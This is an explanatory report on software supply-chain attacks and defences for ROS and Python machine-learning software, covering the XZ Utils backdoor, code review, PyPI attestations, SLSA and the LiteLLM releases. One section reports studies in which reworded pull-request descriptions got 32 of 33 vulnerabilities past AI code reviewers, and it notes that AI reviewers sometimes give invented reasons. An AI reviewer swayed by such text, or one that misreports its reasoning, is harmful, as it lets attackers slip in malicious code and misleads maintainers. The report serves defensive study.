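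They did not test any way of detecting the attack. For the package, they suggest code signing, secure and reproducible builds, and comparing hashes with a trusted registry. For the vehicle, they suggest that each node check whether incoming values are physically plausible. A simple range check would probably have missed most of the forged messages, because a stop sign can be 5 metres away and a throttle of zero is a normal command. It might work better to look for contradictions, such as a sign whose distance keeps jumping between two values, or for a second publisher on a topic that should have only one.

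The experiment also suggests some simple precautions. A robot's operator can install SROS 2 only from the official repository and create the keystore on a computer with no network connection, so that an altered tool cannot send it to an attacker. After a suspected theft, the operator has to create a new keystore and replace the files on every robot that used the old one, because the stolen credentials remain valid even after the package is uninstalled.

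Many robots lack this protection. Sakib and colleagues cite research that found developers often disable it because it slows messages. An attacker on the network of such a robot could send the same forged commands without stealing credentials.

### Malicious ROS packages outside the laboratory

No malicious ROS package appears to have been found outside research. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* calls the SROS 2 demonstration particularly concerning and compares it with the 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used across Linux. The demonstration was an experiment, and the XZ backdoor did not target robots. The lack of known cases is only moderately reassuring, because tampering in 2019 has not been ruled out and security companies focus far more on PyPI than on ROS.

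Attackers would have opportunities outside the official repository. Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, collected data on 4,429 ROS-related Docker images, which had been downloaded 74.7 million times. Images from outside the major verified publishers accounted for 7.6 million (10.2%) of those downloads. These figures count downloads, not robots, and Shen and colleagues do not suggest that any of the images are malicious. But they do show that people commonly use third-party ROS software, as the victim did in the SROS 2 experiment.

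They also found 5,322 ROS-related repositories on GitHub, with 3,636 owners. Only 76 were marked as official, and more than 2,000 had fewer than five stars, meaning that fewer than five users had bookmarked them. A malicious change to one of these could go unnoticed for a long time because few people look at them.

Volunteers also package ROS for Linux distributions that it does not officially support. Some use the Arch User Repository, where any user can publish build instructions and take over packages that have no maintainer. In June 2026, attackers took over and altered many packages there, according to Arch Linux's *Active AUR malicious packages incident*. It is not clear whether any ROS packages were affected. Arch Linux advised users to read every change to the build instructions and installation scripts before updating.

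### Remote access that a vendor builds in

In 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that the Go1, a robot dog from the Chinese company Unitree, came with an undocumented remote-access service called CloudSail preinstalled. The service connected the robot to an outside server when it had internet access. Anyone with the right key, not only the manufacturer, could use that connection to control the robot.

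As in the SROS 2 experiment, an outsider with the right credentials could operate someone else's robot. But no attacker had to alter a package or steal a signing key, because the service was part of the product. A vendor may include such a service for customer support, so its presence does not prove malicious intent. It is still dangerous if owners don't know about it, because they can't turn it off or notice when somebody else obtains the key.

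Most defences against malicious packages would not help here, because a signature on the vendor's software would be genuine and an owner without the source code has nothing to compare the software with. A more useful check is to connect a new robot to an isolated network, record which outside servers it tries to contact, and block any connection the vendor cannot explain.

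## Review of source changes and release workflows

Most of the attackers described so far used a misleading name or a stolen credential. The person who put a backdoor into XZ Utils in 2024 had instead contributed to the project for more than two years and become one of its maintainers. The usual defence against a harmful change from a trusted contributor is code review, in which someone other than the author reads a change before the project accepts it. Review failed in this case, partly because the reviewers missed things and partly because some of the malicious code was not where they would have looked.

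### How the XZ Utils attacker became a maintainer

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools for Linux. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). Lasse Collin maintained it for years, almost alone and without pay.

Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins in October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless change. In spring 2022 two other accounts complained about slow progress and urged the maintainer, Lasse Collin, to hand over the work. Collin reminded them that this was "an unpaid hobby project". Neither account seems to have existed anywhere else online, and Cox thinks they were probably fakes. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the repository directly, and by March 2023 he was also building releases.

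Jia Tan earned this trust with ordinary work, and only eight of Jia Tan's commits were malicious. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, classified every line that Jia Tan changed and found more documentation and translation than program code. Such changes get little scrutiny, but they keep a contributor visibly active. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's code reasonably well.

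### What the repository contained and what it lacked

In February 2024, Jia Tan added the payload to the repository inside compressed test files. Compression libraries need odd and damaged files for testing, and the project had already documented that many of its test files were made by hand and so had no source code. The new files did nothing by themselves, because nothing in the public repository unpacked the payload.

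*On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) explains that XZ releases came with archives that GitHub generated from the repository and others that a maintainer uploaded by hand. Only the uploaded archives contained the backdoor's trigger, an altered build script called `build-to-host.m4`. When a Linux distribution built its package from an uploaded archive, the script extracted the payload and linked it into liblzma, the project's compression library.

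The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, the program that most Linux machines use for remote login. Debian and several other distributions modify OpenSSH to work with systemd, which starts a machine's services. The modified version loads systemd's library, which in turn loads liblzma. Unmodified OpenSSH does not use liblzma. The backdoor replaced a function that OpenSSH uses to check login keys, so anyone with the attacker's private key could run commands on the machine without logging in.

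The developer Andres Freund found the backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that logins had become slow. It had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, but no stable release.

### What reviewers could have noticed

Reading the test files would not have helped, since they were compressed binary data. But Freund (2024) reports in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that no test in version 5.6.0 used them, so a reviewer could have asked what they were for. On 9 March, Jia Tan replaced two of the files and said that the originals contained random data, which a fixed seed would now make reproducible. That explanation implies that a program generated the files, and a reviewer could have asked to see it.

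In late February, Jia Tan made one malicious change in plain text, adding a small typing error to a program that checks whether the machine supports Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program can access. The error made the check always fail, so XZ would always be built without that protection. The record lists Collin as the person who committed the change. Cox thinks Collin probably missed the error, which would mean that a second person had a chance to read a malicious change and let it through.

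The altered build script was in the release archive but not the repository, so a review of the repository could not have found it. Someone would have had to compare the two. Even then, the extra file alone would not have looked suspicious, because release archives often contain generated build files that the repository lacks.

The backdoor was built only into Debian-style and RPM packages for x86-64 processors. Many servers that train models use these packages and processors, as do robots with an ordinary PC inside that run Ubuntu, the main platform for ROS. On 28 March, Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to adopt the backdoored version, about four weeks before the release of Ubuntu 24.04, the version that ROS 2 Jazzy runs on. Many smaller robots use ARM processors, so this version of the backdoor would not have affected them.

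### Second approvals, protected branches and binary files

A project on GitHub can set its main branch to block direct changes, stop anyone from rewriting the branch's history, and require approval from someone other than the author. Imtiaz and Williams (2022) point out in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* that two-person review can protect a project if an attacker takes over one maintainer's account or one maintainer turns malicious.

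XZ had two maintainers, so it could have required a second approval, but the Landlock change suggests that a tired or trusting colleague may approve a bad change. Approval also gives little protection if an attacker controls the accounts that give it, as happened with LiteLLM 1.107.0, a signed malicious release. Blocking changes to existing commit history would have made no difference at XZ, because Jia Tan never rewrote any, according to Przymus and Durieux. A protected branch also doesn't control what a maintainer puts into a release archive.

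PyPI advises projects not to let contributors commit binary or otherwise unreadable files, citing the XZ backdoor. A compression library can hardly follow this advice strictly, and robotics and machine-learning projects have a similar difficulty because their tests often need images, sensor recordings or small trained models. A project can still ask for a script that generates each file, or record where the file came from.

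*Build Code is Still Code* (2026) proposes running each stage of a build separately and giving it access only to the files it needs. The stages that configure and compile XZ would then have been unable to open the test files that hid the payload. This works even if every reviewer misses the payload, but somebody has to define the stages correctly for each project.

### Auditing a pipeline definition

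The files that define a build pipeline need review too, because a mistake in one can let a stranger run commands, as at Ultralytics. zizmor is a free tool that checks GitHub Actions files for common mistakes, including excessive permissions and leaked credentials. One of the problems it looks for, template injection, occurs when a pipeline pastes text from an outsider into a command:

```yaml
# Unsafe
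- run: echo "Checking ${{ github.event.pull_request.title }}"

# Repaired
- env:
    TITLE: ${{ github.event.pull_request.title }}
  run: echo "Checking $TITLE"
```

Anyone who opens a pull request chooses its title. The unsafe version has the same flaw as the Ultralytics job, so the shell may run part of the title as a command. In the repaired version, GitHub stores the title in an environment variable, and the shell reads the command before filling in the title as plain text. zizmor's *Audit Rules* gives examples of this and other mistakes, along with fixes.

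The repair fixes only one flaw, so if the job also runs an outside contributor's code with access to the project's secrets, the project needs to change the trigger or the permissions too. Running zizmor on every change to the pipeline also makes sense, because a flaw can return after a fix, as it did at Ultralytics.

zizmor can fail on unusual files. The security company's blog post Trail of Bits' *We hardened zizmor's GitHub Actions static analyzer* (2026) describes crashes on files that use YAML anchors, a way to write a passage once and reuse it elsewhere. One crash was in the template-injection check itself. GitHub also accepted some settings that zizmor could not read. Trail of Bits fixed the anchor crashes, but a project should still treat a crashed audit as a failed one. And zizmor reads only GitHub Actions files, so it would not have examined the build script in the XZ archive.

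### How PyTorch and ROS admit code

PyTorch receives far more changes than one person could read. The package-data site ecosyste.ms lists 17,009 commits by 1,352 people in a year, or about 47 a day. One of the most frequent committers is PyTorch MergeBot, a program that merges changes on behalf of developers. The repository's history can still show who approved a change. For example, the commit message for *Add OpenSSF Scorecard Action* records the pull request it came from and two approvers.

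For ROS 2's core packages, the *Core Maintainer Guide* requires review of all incoming code, approval from at least one maintainer who is not the author, and successful tests on Linux, macOS and Windows. The guide does not cover most ROS packages, which belong to outside maintainers who decide for themselves whether anyone reviews their code.

An outside maintainer's package does get a review when it enters a ROS distribution, but the reviewer looks mainly at its description. According to ROS's contribution guide for rosdistro, a reviewer checks that:

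- the source repository is public;
- it contains a licence file, and the licence is an accepted open-source one;
- each package's `package.xml` file states that licence;
- the repository contains at least one ROS package;
- the names follow ROS's naming rules.

If the package was in an earlier ROS distribution, the reviewer also checks that its repository addresses have not changed. The review checklist does not include reading the code.

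Later versions get even less attention. When a maintainer runs the release tool bloom, it opens a request to change the package's version number in rosdistro. ROS's *rosdistro Review Guidelines* state that these requests will be "merged without further review", except during the freeze before each batch of packages goes public. A maintainer who gained trust as Jia Tan did could therefore release a backdoored update without anyone else at ROS reading it.

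This is understandable given the volume. One batch for the Lyrical release of ROS 2 in August 2026 contained 129 new packages and 372 updates (Open Robotics, 2026). A tool called rosdistro-reviewer now comments on requests automatically. Open Robotics' *New automation for validating rosdistro changes* says the tool should help reviewers decide faster. The tool's published checks cover the naming of dependency keys and file formatting, but it does not examine a package's code.

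Some of ROS's other rules do limit an attacker. Two people must approve each new dependency key. A package that depends on a PyPI project through a pip key cannot enter the official apt repository, so users have to build it from source. The release manager considers requests to take over a package case by case, although this may not cover a co-maintainer whom the existing maintainer invites into the source repository.

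Because the build farm works from Git repositories, a maintainer repeating the XZ attack would have to put the trigger in either the source repository or the release repository. Both are public, so somebody could find it, but the process doesn't require anyone to look.

### How much code has anyone reviewed?

Imtiaz and Williams measured how much of the code in package updates had been reviewed. They examined up to ten recent updates per package for the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four registries. Their tool, Depdive, traced each changed line to a commit and checked for evidence that a second person had been involved. Only 11% of the updates were fully reviewed, and 36.5% had no review.

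PyPI packages had higher code review coverage than packages in the other registries. In the median PyPI update, 52.7% of the changed code had been reviewed, compared with 5.9% for npm. Even so, 30% of PyPI updates had no reviewed code. Coverage tended to be either very high or very low, probably because many small teams review outside contributors' changes but not their own. NumPy, which much of machine learning depends on, had high but incomplete coverage.

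These figures may overstate how common review is. Depdive counted a change as reviewed if one person proposed it and another merged it, even if the second person left no comment. It also counted a commit as reviewed if its recorded author and committer were different people. By that rule, the malicious Landlock change in XZ would have counted as reviewed.

Other problems affect the figures in different directions. Depdive could not detect reviews outside the tools it recognised. It excluded files that were in a package but not in its repository, and 34.3% of the PyPI updates contained such files. It also failed on about 30% of the PyPI updates the researchers selected. The data are from 2021.

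Scorecard, an OpenSSF tool, rates a repository's security practices from 0 to 10. *Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software* (2025) ran it on 3,248 repositories and found that only 15.1% required approval from at least one reviewer and 27% prevented people from rewriting or deleting the main branch. *Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security* (2026) reports a median score of 2.9 for research software, compared with 3.9 for Apache Software Foundation projects. These results are relevant because much robotics and machine-learning code begins as research software, though they cover other fields too.

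rclcpp, the library C++ programs use to access ROS 2, has a Scorecard score of 7.2 on deps.dev, a site for data on open-source packages. Scorecard found approvals for 26 of the 30 rclcpp changes it sampled. Some of the other four may have been routine version updates, which ROS's release tool normally pushes straight to the repository. torchrec, a PyTorch library for recommendation systems, scored only 4.4 in August 2025, although every sampled change had been reviewed (ecosyste.ms).

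The overall score is a weak measure of review because it also reflects many other practices. The code-review result is more useful, but it shows only that somebody approved a change, not how carefully they read it.

### AI-assisted review and its errors

A language model can read every change, including the long and tedious ones that people skim, and might have helped with XZ. In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025), researchers compiled a clean version of liblzma and the backdoored 5.6.0. They had GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini summarise how the compiled files differed and then judge whether the summaries described malicious changes.

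GPT-5 classified both sets of summaries as malicious. GPT-5 mini classified GPT-5's summaries as malicious but its own as benign. GPT-5 mini's summaries evidently contained enough evidence, since GPT-5 identified the attack from them. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single case, which is so famous that it may have been in the models' training data. Both models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

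Misleading text can distort a model's judgement. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises several experiments that show this, mostly with ordinary vulnerabilities rather than backdoors. In one, Shahriar and colleagues added information such as the author's identity or a note that an earlier analysis had marked the code safe, which affected the verdicts of all eight models tested. The added information mainly changed how readily the models flagged code as unsafe, and had less effect on their ability to tell safe code from unsafe code.

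Alexopoulos and colleagues rewrote pull request descriptions to make dangerous changes look harmless. By repeatedly revising the wording, they got 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities past AI review systems like those that projects use. Crude reassurances sometimes made the models more likely to flag a change. An attacker who can run the same reviewer in private could presumably refine the wording this way before submitting anything.

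Thornton found that misleading code comments had no significant effect on leading models. That test had only 100 samples and did not test misleading descriptions of the change, so it does not contradict the result of Alexopoulos and colleagues. But it suggests that the weakness depends on the model and on where the misleading text appears.

A further experiment, ALIBI, found that removing comments the model could not verify worked better than telling it to distrust them. A project could likewise have the model assess a change before giving it the author's explanation. Jia Tan's account of the replaced test files, for example, could mislead a model or a person. The explanation is still useful afterwards, because a mismatch between it and what the change does is a warning sign.

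*Trusting the Tool* reports that an AI reviewer may give invented or unverifiable reasons even when its verdict is correct. A maintainer who has to check those reasons saves less time than the number of correct verdicts would suggest. AI review therefore seems most useful as an extra check that can flag problems, and a project should not count it as one of its two required approvals.

### Who should do the reviewing

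Many projects have only one maintainer, so a rule requiring a second approval would stop their work. Przymus and Durieux also describe the maintainer's dilemma at XZ. Treating every helpful newcomer as a suspect drives away the people a struggling project needs, but Jia Tan looked much like an enthusiastic volunteer. AI tools could now make it easier to produce the kind of small fixes and translations that built Jia Tan's reputation. Przymus and Durieux suggest crediting automated contributions to the tool, so nobody gains trust from them.

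Users cannot make up for missing review on their own. An AI system like the one Cesarano and Monperrus measured, with 392 million lines of code, is too large for any user to read. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes shared collections of packages that several people have reviewed and tested in isolation, so that each user would not have to repeat the work.

The proposal cites XZ as an attack that such a collection would have made harder. Review by several people could plausibly have done so, but the isolated test is less likely to have helped. The XZ trigger worked only during a Debian-style or RPM package build, and the backdoor checked for signs of analysis. A test that built the software another way would have shown nothing unusual. The reviewers would also need to be paid and to keep up with new releases.

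According to PyPI, Alpha-Omega funds Seth Larson's security post at Python, and Amazon Web Services funds PyPI's own security engineer. These posts improve the registry and its tools, but two people cannot review all the packages on it. Przymus and Durieux call for lasting funding for critical projects and for several organisations to share control of them. XZ received help only after the attack, when a long-term contributor became its second maintainer. By then, Collin had almost three years of Jia Tan's commits to review again.

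Users with limited time can focus on the code that nobody else has reviewed, which Imtiaz and Williams designed Depdive to identify automatically. The median PyPI update in their data changed only about 77 lines. Users can realistically read the unreviewed part of an update of that size for a package that controls a robot's motors or handles a company's cloud keys, but not for every package in an install.

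## How signatures and provenance records work

Reviewing a project's source code protects users only if the file they install came from that source. The XZ Utils release archive, for example, contained a build script that the public repository did not have. Hashes, signatures and provenance attestations can each supply part of the evidence that a file came from the reviewed source.

### What a lock-file hash can and cannot show

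A lock file needs hashes as well as version numbers, because PyPI accepts new files for an existing release for up to 14 days. An attacker with a stolen token could add a malicious wheel to a release that had only a source distribution, and pip would normally prefer the wheel. *Securing Python projects from supply-chain attacks* (Schütze, 2026) therefore recommends recording a hash for every file.

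In October 2026, GitHub began a public preview of its promised lock file for pipeline actions. The file also covers actions that a project's chosen actions use, but Schütze notes that many tools don't fully support it yet.

Package managers differ in how readily they check hashes. For *Package managers have an integrity problem* (2026), Keegan Ryan set up a fake registry that inserted malicious code into genuine packages and tested 25 package managers against it. uv detected the change if the project had a lock file, whereas pip needed extra steps. Only Go's package manager and vcpkg verified every package they downloaded.

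Even a strict hash check cannot show that a file was ever the right one. *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) gives this as the main reason for adding signatures.

### What a signature adds

A signature's value depends on what the key holder does before signing. Debian, for instance, builds packages on its own machines from source that approved packagers upload, so the signature that apt checks is evidence that Debian built the package.

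PyPI accepts finished files from anyone with an account. If PyPI signed each one, the signature would show only that a download matched the original upload. Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that such a signature would expose a tampered copy on another server, but that a malicious release uploaded with a stolen token would get a valid signature too.

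PyPI used to let maintainers add their own signatures, using the older PGP system, but ended this in May 2023. *PEP 740* (Woodruff, Tuesca and Ingram, 2024), the proposal that introduced attestations, reports that only a tiny share of uploads had PGP signatures and that nobody could meaningfully verify most of those. PyPI had no way to link public keys to maintainers.

### From identity token to upload

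Attestations avoid that problem because the build pipeline signs the file under its own identity, and PyPI already knows which pipeline should publish the project. The signing itself uses Sigstore, a free public service that issues short-lived certificates. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024), by the security company that helped build the feature, explains how this works with Trusted Publishing. On GitHub, the main steps are:

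1. A maintainer tells PyPI which repository and workflow may publish the project. A workflow is a pipeline defined in a file such as `release.yml`. The maintainer does this only once.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it an identity token, a signed message that names the repository, the workflow and the commit.
3. The workflow creates a temporary pair of keys and sends the public key to Sigstore with the identity token. Sigstore returns a certificate that links the key to the workflow and expires after ten minutes.
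4. The workflow uses the private key to sign a short statement containing the release file's name and hash.
5. The workflow records the signature in Sigstore's transparency log, a public record that anyone can search and that only permits additions. The log returns a signed time and proof of the entry.
6. The workflow proves its identity to PyPI, receives a short-lived permission to upload, and sends the file with its attestation.
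7. PyPI checks the attestation against the publisher that the maintainer registered and rejects the upload if they don't match. Otherwise it publishes both, and anyone can repeat the check later.

Sigstore's certificate makes the information in the identity token public in a form that users can verify for themselves. PyPI could not publish the token itself as evidence, because the token is a secret. If PyPI published only the token's contents, users would have to trust PyPI to report them honestly.

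An attacker who controls the workflow can still publish through it. Schütze suggests requiring a second person to approve each release, which would limit the damage from one compromised account.

The registry also has to identify the repository reliably. Nesbitt reports that npm tightened its version of Trusted Publishing after researchers found that it recorded a repository's name instead of its permanent ID. Someone who took over an abandoned name might have gained the right to publish.

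### A PyPI attestation, field by field

PyPI's technical documentation includes a real attestation for sampleproject, a demonstration package. This is a simplified version, with the encoded parts written out and the long values shortened:

```yaml
statement:
  file: sampleproject-4.0.0-py3-none-any.whl
  sha256: c23e447e...391b6b
  type: PyPI publish attestation, version 1
signature: MEQCIHAI...
certificate:
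  issuer: Sigstore
  repository: pypa/sampleproject
  workflow: .github/workflows/release.yml
  branch: main
  commit: 621e4974...
  valid: 2024-11-06, 22:37:07 to 22:47:07 UTC
log entry:
  number: 147137144
  time: 2024-11-06, 22:37:08 UTC
```

The `file` and `sha256` fields identify one release file by its name and contents. Including the name prevents an attacker from passing off a signed old version as a new one. The `signature` covers the whole statement, so it becomes invalid if either field is changed.

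The `type` field shows that this is a publish attestation, which records the workflow that uploaded the file. PyPI accepts a second type, SLSA provenance, which records the source commit, build platform and instructions used to build the file. A file can have one attestation of each type.

The standard GitHub action for uploading to PyPI creates only the publish attestation by default. Nesbitt found that even the wheel for pip 26.2.2 had only this attestation. It is evidence of which workflow uploaded the file, but not that the workflow built it, because a workflow can upload a file built elsewhere.

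The `certificate` identifies the workflow and contains the public key needed to check the signature. The certificate expired within minutes, but people can still use the attestation years later. The log recorded the signature one second after the certificate became valid, which shows that the workflow signed before the certificate expired.

The log also combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one "root" hash represents them all. Changing an old entry would change the root, so anyone who had kept an earlier root could detect the change. To prove that an entry is in the log, Sigstore supplies the other hashes needed to calculate the root from that entry. In this example, 12 hashes were enough for a section of about 25 million entries.

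A maintainer can also search the log for signatures made in their project's name. If an attacker misuses the project's workflow to sign a release, the public log will include that signature, but someone has to check the log to notice it.

### The test a verifier should apply

Someone who checks an attestation should accept the file only if it passes all of these tests:

1. **The signature is valid.** Sigstore issued the certificate, the log's time falls within the certificate's ten minutes, and the public key in the certificate matches the signature on the statement.
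2. **The file matches.** The verifier calculates the file's hash and gets the value in the statement, and the filename matches too.
3. **The repository and workflow are the expected ones.** The verifier compares the names in the certificate with names obtained beforehand from a source they trust.

The last test is the hardest to automate. Anyone can create a GitHub repository with a workflow called `release.yml` and get a genuine Sigstore certificate for it. PyPI would reject an upload from that repository unless the project had registered it as a publisher. But someone who took over a maintainer's PyPI account could probably register it, and the attestation would then pass PyPI's own check.

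The check is also looser for SLSA provenance, for which PyPI accepts a signature from any workflow in the registered repository. This lets projects build and publish in separate workflows, but a user who relies on the provenance should check which workflow signed it.

Python's standard lock-file format, `pylock.toml`, has fields for the repository and workflow that published each package. In *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations*, Brett Cannon, who wrote the standard, recommends that developers check whether these details have changed or disappeared when they update a dependency. Missing details could mean that someone uploaded the new version with a stolen token.

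A missing attestation stands out only if the project's earlier releases had them. LiteLLM's malicious releases of March 2026 would not have stood out, because the project's earlier releases had no attestations either. It published through CircleCI at the time, which PyPI does not accept as a Trusted Publisher.

A recorded identity also helps if an attacker compromises PyPI itself. Woodruff and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised registry could change a file and omit its attestation. An installer that didn't require an attestation would accept the file, but one that required a signature from a particular workflow would reject it. The attacker could not create a replacement attestation without also compromising that workflow or Sigstore.

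None of these tests checks what the code does, so the first two malicious Ultralytics releases would have passed them all. The same problem happened again with LiteLLM 1.107.0 in October 2026.

### SLSA levels and in-toto

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that grades how well a build is protected and documented. in-toto, which Santiago Torres-Arias and colleagues published in 2019, can cover several steps, such as testing, building and packaging. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps and who may perform each one. Each step produces a signed record of its input and output files, and a verifier compares these records with the plan.

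| Method | What it requires | A threat it stops | A threat it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLSA Build Level 1 | A record of how the project built the file | A maintainer accidentally releases a build of the wrong commit | An attacker writes a false record |
| SLSA Build Level 2 | A hosted service runs the build and signs the record | An attacker alters the file after the build | A malicious job interferes with the build |
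| SLSA Build Level 3 | The service also isolates builds and keeps its signing keys away from them | One build poisons a cache that another uses | A maintainer puts malicious code in the source |
| in-toto plan | Each step has a signed record that fits the plan | An attacker swaps a file between two steps | An authorised person or machine performs a step maliciously |

A method stops the threat listed only if someone checks the record and rejects a file that fails.

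PyPI uses in-toto's format for its statements but does not require a plan that covers every step. So a publish attestation alone can't show that the project tested the file or that the file stayed the same between the build and the upload.

Projects usually assess their own SLSA level. In May 2026, the maintainer of a small library for handling advertising consent claimed Level 2 because its releases came from GitHub's hosted machines and had Sigstore signatures, according to a commit message displayed by Coveralls (2026). These are sensible grounds, but users who rely on the level should still confirm them.

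Level 3 is currently the highest build level. *GitHub Actions上で証明書を付与するサプライチェーン構築* (songmu, 2026), a Japanese guide to signing releases on GitHub, describes it as fairly easy to reach on that platform. The guide's method is to run the build in a separate, reusable workflow and sign the result with GitHub's own attestation action. That workflow should not restore a shared cache, because the miner got into Ultralytics through one.

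Other projects have found SLSA harder to adopt. Nesbitt cites a study of 1,523 GitHub issues about SLSA that found the main obstacles were complicated implementation and unclear communication.

### Signing model files

A PyPI attestation covers a release file, but not a model that the package downloads later. OpenSSF's model-signing project provides a way to sign the model itself. A model often consists of many files, including its settings, the data it uses to process text, and several parts of its weights. The signing tool hashes each file and signs a list of the hashes. The signer can use a Sigstore identity or their own key.

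To verify the model, a user recalculates the hashes and checks who signed the list. This would detect the change if someone broke into a hosting account and replaced part of the weights. It would not make a malicious pickle safe to load, because the person who wrote the pickle can also sign it. The attacker behind the fake Alibaba packages could have signed the model inside them, and the signature would have been valid for the attacker's own identity.

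The program that loads a model also has to check its signature. PyTorch's ordinary loading function does not, so a developer has to verify the files first or use a toolkit that verifies them. A toolkit that downloads models automatically, such as Ultralytics, would be a good place for this check because its developers know who should have signed the models.

### What a software bill of materials records

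A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a piece of software. It usually gives each component's name and version, and often its hash and the other components it needs. A signed SBOM shows who produced the list and that nobody has changed it since.

An SBOM is most useful after someone discovers a malicious release. A company that keeps SBOMs for all its robots can search them for LiteLLM 1.82.8 without logging in to every machine. In *Signing is for the bad days*, Nesbitt mentions GUAC, a tool that combines many SBOMs and attestations so that users can find everything a newly discovered problem affects.

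An SBOM does not show whether a component is safe. An SBOM for a PyTorch nightly build in December 2022 could have listed torchtriton correctly without revealing that it was the attacker's version. SBOMs also describe software at one moment, so they may omit a package that someone installed later or a model that a program downloaded on first use.

SBOMs and provenance records also contain different information, and a project may supply only one of them for a given package. *Verify release integrity*, from the documentation for dfetch, a tool that fetches source code, lists build provenance and an SBOM for the tool's installer but only an SBOM for its PyPI wheel. A user who sees an attestation for the wheel therefore needs to check what kind it is.

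### How many projects publish attestations

According to PyPI (2025), 17% of files uploaded to PyPI in 2025 had an attestation, and more than 20% came through Trusted Publishing. PyPI accepts attestations only from Trusted Publishers, so most files uploaded through Trusted Publishing had one. By November 2024, 19,578 projects had registered for Trusted Publishing, and by the end of 2025 more than 50,000 used it.

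These percentages count uploads, so an obscure package that releases every day affects them more than a popular one that releases twice a year. Trail of Bits also tracks the 360 most downloaded packages. When attestations became generally available in November 2024, 5% of those packages had them, but about two-thirds of the 360 had not released a new version since the feature was switched on. The 5% figure is now two years old and probably much too low.

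Several machine-learning projects have adopted the system. ONNX, a format and set of tools for moving models between programs, publishes attestations and gives users a command to check them. The command specifies the expected repository but not the workflow, so it performs only part of the third test above. Ultralytics was already publishing attestations when attackers compromised it in 2024, and LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing after the March 2026 attack.

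ROS relies on the signed index of its apt repository and does not appear to publish attestations, which are signed records of how individual packages were built. Its build farm builds packages from a known source repository, which an attestation would record among other details. Attestations could help investigators trace a suspicious package to its source. But they would not have settled the doubts about the 2019 intrusion if the intruders could also have signed false ones on the build farm.

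### Who checks the records

The main criticism of attestations is that they don't protect users at install time if the installer doesn't check them. In Keegan Ryan's October 2026 tests, only Go's package manager verified signatures by default, and pip and uv were among the tools with missing or incomplete verification. Trail of Bits made the same criticism of its own work in 2024, calling the lack of installer checks unacceptable as a permanent state. It was then developing a way to add these checks to pip through plugins, which had not been released when the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations* last covered it.

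The criticism is right about installation, but the records have other uses. PyPI checks attestations at upload, and investigators used them to distinguish the two methods behind the Ultralytics attack. Nesbitt argues that signing seems pointless on ordinary days because its benefits appear only when something goes wrong. Projects therefore have good reason to publish attestations now, since nobody can create a trustworthy record of a past build after an attack.

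PyPI has also made the records easier for people to use. In November 2026 it added a security tab to each project's page, along with warnings about suspicious changes. Pogorelec (2026), in *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab*, reports that PyPI displays a warning when:

- only some of a release's files have attestations;
- files in the same release come from different repositories or build systems;
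- the repository or workflow differs from that of an earlier release;
- a project that used to provide attestations stops doing so.

The last warning would have applied to the Ultralytics releases of 7 December 2024, but none of the four warnings would have flagged the earlier releases from the poisoned pipeline. A warning can also have an innocent cause, such as a project moving to a new repository. PyPI (2026) stresses that a release with no attestations isn't necessarily malicious, and advises users to consider the maintainer's history and the project's activity instead.

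Many users will never see these warnings, because pip doesn't show PyPI's web pages during an install. OpenSSF's *Clearer Security Signals* (2026) reports, from interviews and observations, that most users care more about whether a package is useful than whether it is secure, and that less experienced users need an explanation of what an attestation means.

AI coding assistants also rarely look at signatures or provenance records. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) describes 1,920 trials in which assistants had to install research software. The assistants opened a signature, an attestation, an SBOM or a statement of the project's official download channels in only 9 of them, and verified none of these records. Publishing the records is therefore unlikely, on its own, to protect people who leave installation to an assistant.

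A company can automate the check without waiting for pip or uv to do so. If its machines install only from a private registry, it can verify each new file before adding it and hold back any release whose publisher has changed or whose attestation has disappeared. Trail of Bits suggested in 2024 that organisations with full control over their builds could add verification in this way. The company would still need a separate rule for the many packages that have never had attestations, since rejecting them all would make most Python projects impossible to install.

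## A signed malicious release, and comparing packages with their source

On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's official pipeline "built, signed and published" a credential stealer, the company later said. LiteLLM had tightened its release process after the March compromise, in which attackers used a stolen credential to upload two malicious versions. This time the attacker used the release process, so the signatures were genuine. Someone found the tampering only by comparing the published files with the public source.

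### How the attacker reached the pipeline

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), LiteLLM's own root-cause analysis, traces the attack to a mistake on 27 May. A configuration file in one of the company's public repositories contained the master key to its LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents write code and propose changes on GitHub. The company soon noticed, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key. The key still needed revoking because someone could have copied the file before the commit was overwritten.

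The agent platform needed a GitHub token to propose changes. LiteLLM had given it one from the account that owned its whole GitHub organisation, rather than from a separate account with narrow permissions. On 10 October the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and copied the token, which gave owner-level access to every repository. GitHub normally asks owners to confirm their identity again before sensitive actions, but not before actions taken with that type of token.

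The attacker then added commits to branches of internal repositories, which started pipeline jobs that sent out any secrets they could read. These included similar tokens for two engineers with maintainer rights. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026) reports that Socket found traces of such jobs in LiteLLM's GitHub repository, which supports the company's date of 10 October.

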